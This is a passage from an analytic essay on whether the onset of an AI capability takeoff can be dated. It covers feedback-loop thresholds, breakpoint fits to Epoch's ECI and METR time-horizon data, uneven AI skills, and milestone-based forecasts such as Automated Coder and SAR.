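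This answer could easily change, because the 9% is an average over about a year and a half and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The returns ratio is just as uncertain. Excluding small-scale training, the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 2.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. If research effort tripled each year, these estimates would imply returns ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. At 0.8, even full automation could not sustain an acceleration. At 2.1, the required gain would drop to about 7% per point, which the estimate of 9% already exceeds.

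They also describe a second way to estimate how much capability raises research effort, which gives a much lower figure. This method calculates the gain per ECI point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15% per point, labs would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. This share isn't public, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. It may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

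Examples of AI agents improving an algorithm don't settle the question. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, a good first day is weak evidence of how much it will add later in the season.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a note in which two of the nine researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

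### Which loop counts?

The calculation leaves out money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make AI more capable still. An AI company could therefore be below the threshold if its supply of chips is fixed but above it if its revenue buys more. Cunningham and colleagues have a version of their condition that includes such economic loops but haven't yet estimated it. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

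Different kinds of progress can also have different thresholds. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using 50 hours of computing time, and AI makes the second step a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and further progress on the second step can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as making algorithms more efficient, without accelerating on most other things people want from AI.

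The answer may also depend on whether one looks at a single company or the whole industry. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how much a small gain in AI capability boosts later research with how much harder further progress has become. Above 1, the effects of small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Suppose an industry has two labs, each with a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gets an effect of 0.5 from the other's advances. Neither lab could sustain an acceleration alone, but the number for the pair is 1.1, so the industry would have crossed the threshold.

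### A threshold that nobody notices

Crossing the threshold might go unnoticed at the time. Burtsev shows that amplification begins at a rate of zero and increases smoothly, so a system that has just crossed can be hard to tell apart from one that is only progressing faster. With the baseline speed in his simulations and a reproduction number of 1.1, a small lead would take almost 90 years to double.

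In one of his simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches his illustrative level for AGI. If we ignore the half-year delay in his feedback loop, the number stays above 1 for about five years, during which the pace of progress rises by only about 2%. Slightly weaker feedback (2.8 instead of 3 on his scale) would keep the number below 1 throughout and delay AGI by only about half a year. The feedback still matters a great deal, because AGI arrives after 12.9 years in this case and after 24 years with no feedback, but most of that difference would remain if the number never passed 1.

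In Burtsev's fastest simulation, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. The reproduction number is already 3.75 when the simulation begins, so it must have crossed the threshold earlier. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different possibilities, and he says nobody has direct estimates of the most important ones. Even so, they show that the threshold and the dramatic part of a takeoff can be years apart.

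Extra money, chips and staff can make progress much faster without changing the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. The number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, and rise above 1 again if somebody invents a new kind of AI with more room for improvement. It could therefore cross 1 several times, and people would have to decide which crossing, if any, was the start of the takeoff.

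### Why an acceleration may not become an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a stricter meaning than the usual one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this requires much more than acceleration. The important quantity is the generation time, or how long it takes to go around the feedback loop once.

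If AI's level A follows the equation dA/dt = A² and starts at 2, it reaches infinity at t = 0.5. If improvement instead comes in steps, and each generation of AI adds A² to the level it started from, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after any number of generations.

AI could reach infinity by a given date only if it got through infinitely many generations before then. It does so in Solomonoff's example, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the generations instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many of them would not fit into any finite time, however much each one improved the AI.

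Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. He describes a plausible path in which AI progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. The acceleration between the two exponentials is a distinct period that could reasonably be called a takeoff, but it has no exact start or end.

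People living through the acceleration couldn't tell from its early stages whether it was heading for infinity. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite at every date. Whether a process goes to infinity depends on how it behaves at levels of capability that nobody has yet observed. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

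Ord also points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That speedup could matter enormously without crossing any of these thresholds.

### Can the threshold serve as an onset?

People can define the start of a takeoff as the point at which progress begins to sustain its own acceleration, as long as they say which feedback loop they mean and which inputs they are treating as fixed. So Martin was wrong if he meant that graded recursive self-improvement can never have an exact start, though he was closer to right about whether people would be able to see it.

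People might only be able to date the crossing years later, but that alone wouldn't disqualify it as a starting point, since historians date most things afterwards. The bigger problem is that the date would be imprecise. Suppose the strength of the loop rises by 0.2 a year, and researchers can measure it to within 0.4 in either direction. They could then be wrong about the crossing by two years either way. That would be good enough for a takeoff that lasted decades, but the error could be longer than a fast takeoff itself. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate when an outbreak began to spread, but they may have data on thousands of infections, while AI researchers have only one history, with a few generations of models a year.

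The strength of the loop gives a more useful warning than the date on which it passes 1. If a lab found that its loop had strengthened from 0.3 to 0.8 in a year, it would have good reason to worry before reaching the threshold. Better measurements are possible, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from more capable AI. Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for Intel's engineers in 2008, using old and new computers instead of old and new AI models.

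## Can a start date be read off a curve of AI capability?

Few people outside an AI company can measure the strength of its research loop, but anyone can plot test scores against release dates. Using an upward bend in that curve to date the start of a takeoff works for the kinked curve on Martin's graph, but much less well for real measurements, partly because a curve can become almost vertical with no particular point where the steep rise began.

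### Steep curves with no start

Suppose capability doubles every year, from 1 in year 0 to 1,024 in year 10. On a square chart with ordinary axes, the line stays near the bottom for several years and then rises steeply. Its slope reaches 45 degrees at about year 7.2, and most readers would put the bend near there. If the chart runs to year 20, the 45-degree point moves to year 16.2, and year 7 lies on what looks like a flat stretch. If the chart covers only the first ten years but its vertical axis stops at 128, the point moves to year 4.2.

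The growth is the same in all three charts. An exponential has no special point, because stretching its vertical axis has the same effect as shifting it in time. If capability doubles each year, multiplying every value by eight gives the same curve started three years earlier (8·2^t = 2^(t+3)). Each year adds about as much capability as all the earlier years put together, so people in year 5 and people in year 15 could both think that progress had been slow until recently and was now dramatic.

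A hyperbola grows faster than any exponential:

y = C/(T − t)

Here C is a constant and T is the date at which y becomes infinite. With C = 1, the equation dA/dt = A² produces this curve. It has an exact end date but no start date, because its doublings get shorter throughout and there is no moment when they begin to. y doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so from any moment t the next doubling takes (T − t)/2. Ten years before the end, the next doubling takes five years, the one after that takes two and a half, and so on.

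A historian could still choose a threshold. If the takeoff starts once the next doubling of capability takes less than a year, it starts two years before T. If the threshold is six months, it starts one year before T. The takeoff always lasts twice as long as the chosen doubling time. For the same curve, a historian who chose a ten-year doubling time would report a twenty-year takeoff, which is slow in Bostrom's scheme, and one who chose a one-day doubling time would report a two-day takeoff, which is fast.

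Christiano's definition works better here because people can use it to classify a takeoff without agreeing on when it began. If y is world output, it doubles over the four years from T − 8 to T − 4, and first doubles within a single year between T − 2 and T − 1. Every hyperbola of this form is therefore a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, even though output becomes infinite four years after the four-year doubling ends.

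### The choice of axis

As with the chess ratings, an exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A hyperbola still curves upward on that axis, but plotting 1/y instead turns it into a straight line that falls to zero at T. Any smooth rising curve becomes a straight line on some choice of axis.

This matters for AI because two of the best-known long-run measures use different kinds of scale. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

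The other is the ECI, which builds on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% where the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

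They also worked out how their scale relates to METR's. The best match was

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

where C is a model's capability. Capability at the frontier, meaning among the best models at each date, rose by about 0.55 units a year. That is steady progress along a straight line on their scale, but the formula turns it into a time horizon that multiplies by 7.6 every year. On a chart of time horizons in hours, the same progress looks like a wall. METR estimated 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so if the axis ran to 12 hours, GPT-4 would sit half a percent of the way up.

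A sharp bend, like the one Martin's step function produces, would survive these changes of scale, and researchers have looked for one.

### How to fit a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a date at which the fitted slope of a trend changes. To find one in the ECI, Epoch AI took data from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the models that set a new high score when they came out, which left 17 points. For each of 5,000 candidate dates, Epoch fitted two straight lines that met at that date. It then chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

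The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration, although these two slopes give about 87%.

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, because they have an extra slope and a break date that can be adjusted to the data. Epoch therefore used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The model with a break did better on both, by factors of about 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch redrew the frontier points at random 2,000 times, it beat the single line in 90% of the samples on one score and about 80% on the other.

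There is fairly good evidence that progress on the ECI was faster at the end of the period than at the beginning, but the date of the speedup is much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the size of the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

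### Breaks that aren't there

Comparing a two-line fit with a one-line fit leaves out the possibility that progress sped up gradually. The curve y = t², for example, is smooth and steepens gradually. If someone measures it at regular intervals from year 0 to year 10 and fits two joined lines, the best break is at year 5. If they continue measuring until year 20, the best break moves to year 10. In both cases the second line is three times as steep as the first. The fit shows a large acceleration on a definite date, but that date is only the midpoint of the measurement period.

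Epoch found a break in April 2024, only four months after the midpoint of its record in December 2023. A smooth acceleration would have put the break in roughly the same place. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on data from 2023 onwards and also found a break in April 2024, with a speedup of 1.95 times. They then added models going back to 2019. If the break came only from the choice of window, this should have moved it back towards 2022, but it moved to mid-2024 and the speedup fell to about 1.7 times. This is weak evidence against the break being purely an artefact of the window, because they had only a handful of models from before 2023.

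Epoch AI's first analysis didn't compare the break with a smooth exponential. Its later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight shapes, including a straight line, a line with a kink, and five curves that bend upward smoothly, one of them a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each shape to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

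Epoch did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each individual measure, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The data can therefore support the claim that progress accelerated, but they don't show that it did so at a kink.

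A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on the benchmark's setting, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a break could have been hard to see.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a stronger contrast by measuring what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019 and is still only around three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5. Progress looks much slower on this measure than on METR's chart.

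An index of AI capability could also show a false break if companies began to train harder for the benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two to three months' progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that such training did not inflate scores much, but the comparison doesn't test whether the effect grew during 2024.

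More frequent model releases can make progress look faster when it isn't, because each improvement appears on the chart sooner. To guard against this, Epoch repeated its later analysis with values interpolated between releases, and the main conclusions held.

### Three doubling times from one chart

The doubling time estimated from METR's time horizons depends a lot on where the fit begins. In a January update, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for its 50% horizon. The last column below converts them into growth per year.

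| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The three windows overlap, since the 2019 fit includes all the data in the other two. A jump in growth at some point would produce this pattern, but so would a smooth acceleration. The table contains no breakpoint, so a reader who wanted one would have to fit it separately.

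The curve also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks for the update, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

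In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it fitted each model's success rate. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The effect on the trend is small. If the newest model in a two-year series lost the full 20% and the oldest lost nothing, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 92.

A claim that progress has sped up in the past few months is much more fragile, because it rests on the latest one or two models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but this fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the tasks it had made public. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.7 doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. Lee concludes that the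 apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. A main contributor to the time-horizon work has also written on METR's site (METR, 2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

The problem gets worse as models improve. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but none of METR's tasks take a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning appears on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains that METR draws an exponential because it fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If the horizon had begun to follow a hyperbola a year later, models would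 soon have exceeded the range the test could measure, and METR would have had trouble distinguishing the hyperbola from an exponential.

### How soon could anyone know?

Even a sharp break takes time to show up in the data. On the ECI, the old and new slopes differ by about 7 points a year. Epoch's confidence interval for a recent model such as Claude Opus 4.5 is about 3 points in either direction, and the new line would take roughly five months to rise 3 points above the old one. Scores from the time of the break are less precise. For a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released the day after Epoch's fitted date for the break, the interval is 13 points wide.

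Ho and colleagues tested the delay with simulated data in which AI capability rises steadily until 2027, then rises twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores for imaginary models, added noise, and fitted a trend with one breakpoint, without specifying where the break was. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was more than a chosen multiple of the slope before it.

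With moderate noise, a twofold acceleration was detectable within two to three months, provided all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect.

Ho and colleagues then simulated worlds with no acceleration, and the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one in ten periods that researchers checked contained a real acceleration, and the method detected every one, then at the average rate 1,000 periods would produce 100 correct reports and 342 false ones. Fewer than a quarter of the reports would be correct. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof.

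The simulation also makes a start date easier to find, because its curve has a real kink. If an acceleration built up over several years, researchers would have no sharp change to find, and the date they got would depend partly on when they looked.

The 2024 break took much longer to establish than two or three months. In March 2025, eleven months after Epoch's date, METR's original paper found that growth since 2023 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%, at least on its longer tasks. METR thought the trend might have sped up in 2024 but was not sure. Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, twenty months after the break. When Ho and colleagues ran their own method on the historical data, they found a speedup of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

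Epoch's search also excluded dates near either end of the record. This was sensible, because a line through one or two points can have almost any slope, but it meant the search could not have identified a takeoff that began with the newest models.

### Did a takeoff begin in April 2024?

Even if the 2024 break is real, it could have had several causes other than AI improving itself. Epoch's preferred explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, but it notes that several related changes came within a few months of each other. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting answers right, and gave models more computing power to use while answering. Models also began to write out their reasoning. Because these changes happened together, their effects are hard to separate.

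The dates don't quite match, either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break and a few weeks after the end of Epoch's 90% interval. The method may account for this. Epoch required its two lines to meet, but reasoning models brought a jump in level as well as a steeper slope. If a line rising at 8 points a year jumps by 3 points and continues at 15 points a year, the two lines meet about five months before the jump. So a jump in September could produce a fitted break in April, even though nothing in particular happened then.

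Spending is another possible cause. Ho and colleagues use a simple equation to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods:

C = k·log F + b

C is capability, F is the computation used to train the model, and b is the quality of the methods. Around the break, the annual rise in C went from 0.35 units to 0.69. With the central estimate of k, 0.168, larger training runs could explain the whole change only if the factor by which they grew each year became about seven times as large, for example by going from fourfold to about thirtyfold. Larger training runs are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, although companies could also have spent more on experiments, staff and computing power for answering questions, none of which F includes.

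Many combinations of faster growth in F and faster growth in b could produce the same slope of C. Even someone who knew F exactly could work out only how fast b had risen, not why. The cause could be a clever idea, better training data, more researchers, or AI systems that did some of the research, and we couldn't tell which from a change in slope, however precisely we measured it.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that AI's own research was the main cause in 2024. In the METR figures that Epoch lists, every model released by the date of the break had a time horizon under ten minutes. Such models could help a programmer with small tasks, but they seem too limited to have nearly doubled the pace of the whole field.

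The differences between measures also suggest that AI's help with research may not have caused the acceleration. Epoch found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well, but not on WeirdML. If AI had made researchers much better at improving models in general, one might expect a broader speedup. This evidence is only suggestive, since AI might help most with the kinds of research that improve programming and mathematics.

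Whether the break could count as the start of a takeoff depends on the definition. It doesn't qualify under Bostrom's, because the models of April 2024 were well short of the human baseline. A definition that requires only a lasting bend in the curve would include it, but then any good new training method could start a takeoff, even without self-improvement. An early acceleration that self-improvement didn't cause might still matter a great deal later, if it produced the first models good enough to speed up research.

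There may already be a second break. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But the result depends partly on which models one includes. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that including unreleased models makes the acceleration visible. The result may also depend on the kind of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the time horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied.

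If both breaks are real, a method that allows only one will place it in 2024, in 2025 or at a date in between. The apparent start of the faster trend could then move even if no scores from 2024 were revised.

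## Can a milestone fix the start when AI abilities are uneven?

People can pick a milestone in advance and say that a takeoff begins when AI reaches it, as Bostrom did with his human baseline, instead of looking for a bend in a curve. But it is hard to judge whether AI has reached the milestone when a system is very good at some things and very bad at others. Garfinkel's doubts about a takeoff period came partly from this difficulty.

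### Garfinkel's argument

People's mental skills tend to go together. Someone who is good at mathematics is more likely than average to be good at learning languages, so a single number can describe a person's general ability fairly well. Garfinkel pointed out that AI systems have different skill profiles, so "human-level AI" doesn't refer to a single point. AI passes people at different skills at different times. If those times are far enough apart, there may be no period that stands out from the years around it.

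An invented example with only three skills shows how far apart the dates can be. People score 100 at each skill, and AI starts at 25 on all three. Its coding score doubles every year, its research judgement score every two years, and its physical work score every four years.

| Meaning of "human-level AI" | Year AI gets there |
|---|---|
| Its best skill reaches 100 | 2.0 |
| The average of its three scores reaches 100 | 2.9 |
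| Two of its skills reach 100 | 4.0 |
| All of its skills reach 100 | 8.0 |

All three skills improve at a constant rate, so none of these years looks different from the one before it. Averaging doesn't remove the choice, because the average depends on the scale. If researchers averaged the logarithms of the scores instead, the date would move from 2.9 to 3.4.

Garfinkel conceded that one point might be distinct, when AI systems can together do everything people can. One reason is that people would no longer be needed for any task, so their speed would no longer delay anything. But he warned that this point might come only after many systems already seemed superintelligent. In the invented world it comes in year 8, when AI is 64 times as good as people at coding and four times as good at research judgement. Announcing a takeoff only then would be too late for most of what people wanted the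 word to warn them about.

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) also separated the idea that AGI will emerge suddenly from the idea that its abilities will then grow explosively, which people often confuse. He considered sudden emergence less likely. A takeoff could therefore stand out because of the growth that followed AGI, even if AGI arrived gradually. But this still requires a rough date for AGI, and the candidate dates in the invented world are six years apart.

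Yudkowsky's writing suggests that AI skills may not stay so uneven. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that evolution selected human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and that the same brains later mastered nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. So there must be some way to gain many skills at once with a fairly small change in design. If AI developers found one, AI might pass people at most skills within a short time, and Garfinkel's objection would be much weaker. Yudkowsky accepted that the systems of 2021 covered many tasks without much depth.

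But he and his colleagues accept that AI abilities are uneven. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, recommends against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will be well outside the human range. Like Garfinkel, it treats human-level AI as a poor milestone, but its prediction still leaves room for a dramatic change between the weak systems and the strong ones.

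### How uneven is AI now?

Evidence from late 2026 strongly supports Garfinkel's premise. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same issue, Zvi described AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing. This is one reader's taste rather than a measurement, but few people who can prove a famous theorem would be called remarkably bad at writing.

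Ability is uneven even within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concerns software engineering work that a computer can easily check and that doesn't need many new ideas. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at such tasks even if they would take a person years or decades. For a 90% success rate, he expected the tasks to be more like hours or days of a person's work.

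If we take the horizon to be two working years at a 50% success rate and two working days at 90%, the same system's horizon is 250 times longer at the lower rate (4,000 hours versus 16, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year). Someone who defined human-level programming as finishing a month's work could therefore say that AI had passed it long ago or was nowhere near it, depending on the success rate they required.

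Work inside AI companies seems to be messier than these tasks. Naam finds that data from Google and OpenAI fall short of forecasts based on METR's measurements. He thinks this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as a success or a failure. If he is right, benchmarks tend to test what AI does best, so a system could pass a human milestone on them and still need a lot of help in an ordinary office. The gap may be smaller at Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures and for which Naam had little data.

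### Does a single index solve the problem?

Epoch's index, the ECI, gives each AI model a single score, which counters part of Garfinkel's argument. A newer model usually does better than an older one on many tests at once, so AI models, like people, can be ranked fairly well by one number. The index's method depends on this, since a single score would predict results badly if a model's performance on one test were unrelated to its performance on others.

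But ranking AI models against each other is different from placing people among them. The method treats a model's capability as equal to a test's difficulty when the model scores 50%. If a typical adult scored 50% on a mathematics test with a difficulty of 130 and on a test of practical judgement with a difficulty of 160, the adult's capability would be 130 by the first test and 160 by the second. The best AI models would take almost two years to get from 130 to 160 at the pace Epoch measured after the 2024 break, about 15.5 points a year. More tests would make the adult's average more precise, but they wouldn't bring these two estimates closer together.

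Models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that also combines benchmarks. Early users were not impressed with Astra. Two weeks later, Zvi concluded in *AI #197* that Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using an older Claude model. This is only one experienced user's opinion, but the start of a takeoff depends on what a model can contribute to research, and two models with equal scores might contribute very different amounts.

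An index is therefore a reasonable way to record progress, and people could agree that takeoff starts at, say, 170 points. They would have to choose that number for some reason other than human-level ability, because the index doesn't identify a human level.

### How a weaker definition of AGI lengthens a takeoff

The most common milestone is AGI, and takeoff is then the period from AGI to superintelligence. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls both terms very slippery. She observes that people with very short timelines, such as one or two years, disproportionately have a mild version of AGI in mind. A milder definition makes AGI arrive earlier but doesn't change when superintelligence arrives, so the takeoff appears longer.

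Two forecasters can expect the same future and still appear to disagree about when AGI will come and how fast takeoff will be. For example, both might expect AI to do week-long office projects competently in 2027, to do any remote job as well as a typical professional in 2029, to match the top expert in every field in 2030, and to become superintelligent in 2031. If one uses "AGI" for AI that can do the office projects, that forecaster will predict AGI in 2027 and a four-year takeoff. If the other uses it for AI that matches the top experts, that forecaster will predict AGI in 2030 and a one-year takeoff.

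The difference can affect what people recommend, because four years after AGI sounds like enough time to pass laws and test safeguards, and one year probably doesn't. But for the first three of those four years, AI has not yet matched the top experts. A government that waited until it had would have one year left in either forecast.

AGI and superhuman ability may also arrive together. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) forecast that AI would reach "AGI level" within two to four years and become superhuman at a growing number of things over a similar period. If so, some of the abilities that should mark the end of the takeoff would appear before or around its start.

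### From a fifth of all jobs to all of them

Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled takeoff speeds, allowed for unevenness by measuring how much of people's work AI could do. In his 2023 report, takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can do 100%. He estimated that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

Measuring the percentage of jobs AI can do works much better than asking whether AI is as intelligent as a person. AI can be superhuman at accounting and useless at management, and the percentage reflects both. The scale also has a natural end. As Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI might at first be able to do 2%, 5% or 50% of jobs, and an AGI could, by definition, do all of them.

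A takeoff measured by the share of jobs AI can do has no natural starting point. Suppose AI can do 10% of jobs in 2026, 20% in 2028, 50% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. The takeoff lasts five years if it starts at 10%, three years if it starts at 20%, as in Davidson's scheme, and one year if it starts at 50%. Davidson's choice of 20% is sensible because the effects would be hard to miss, but nothing about the process changes at that point.

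The percentage also depends on how one values the jobs. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a much smaller part of the economy, and AI's share could fall even though AI can do more than before. Using prices from before the change avoids this but gives little weight to jobs that became important later. Someone also has to decide whether an AI that knows how to repair a pipe but has no hands can do a plumber's job.

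A general percentage can also miss the work that matters most for AI progress. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so an AI that could do all of their work and nothing else would be far below 20%, yet it might already be speeding up its own development considerably. Alexander explains takeoff as what happens when AI's contribution to AI research starts to have an effect, so in this case he would presumably date it earlier than Davidson's 20%.

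### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks directly at AI research. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the group imagined AI progress through the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say the scenario's takeoff runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence and takes roughly all of 2027. They found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, although they expected other factors to slow it further. By July 2026, the figure had risen to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

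The AI Futures Project now uses several milestones, which it defines by what an AI company would choose to do. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is more concrete than "human-level" because the company only has to compare how much work it would get done with just the AI or just the engineers, without scoring the AI's individual skills.

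But an AI can pass this comparison without being able to fully replace the engineers. Say a company produces 100 units of software with engineers and AI together, 30 with engineers alone and 40 with AI alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so its AI counts as an Automated Coder. But laying off the engineers would still cut output by 60%, so the company is well short of the full automation that begins the takeoff in *AI 2027*. A historian could reasonably give the two milestones different dates.

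It is also hard to know how close AI is to the milestone. The group originally estimated this from METR's time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that revision brings the expected date forward by about six months without any change in AI systems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

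They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, and to extrapolate the part of the speedup above 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that part is 0.5. Doubling it once makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. This measure is more closely related to the milestone than the length of a test task is, but a forecaster still has to decide how large a speedup an Automated Coder would provide.

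### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on two later milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which sounds like a lower standard, since most white-collar workers are not top experts.

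All of the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put only a 50% chance on an SAR before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a METR report estimating how much AI had already accelerated progress at Anthropic.

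Their methods gave quite different dates for an SAR:

| Method | Expected date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
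| Extending the speedup that staff at AI companies report | Mid-2028 |

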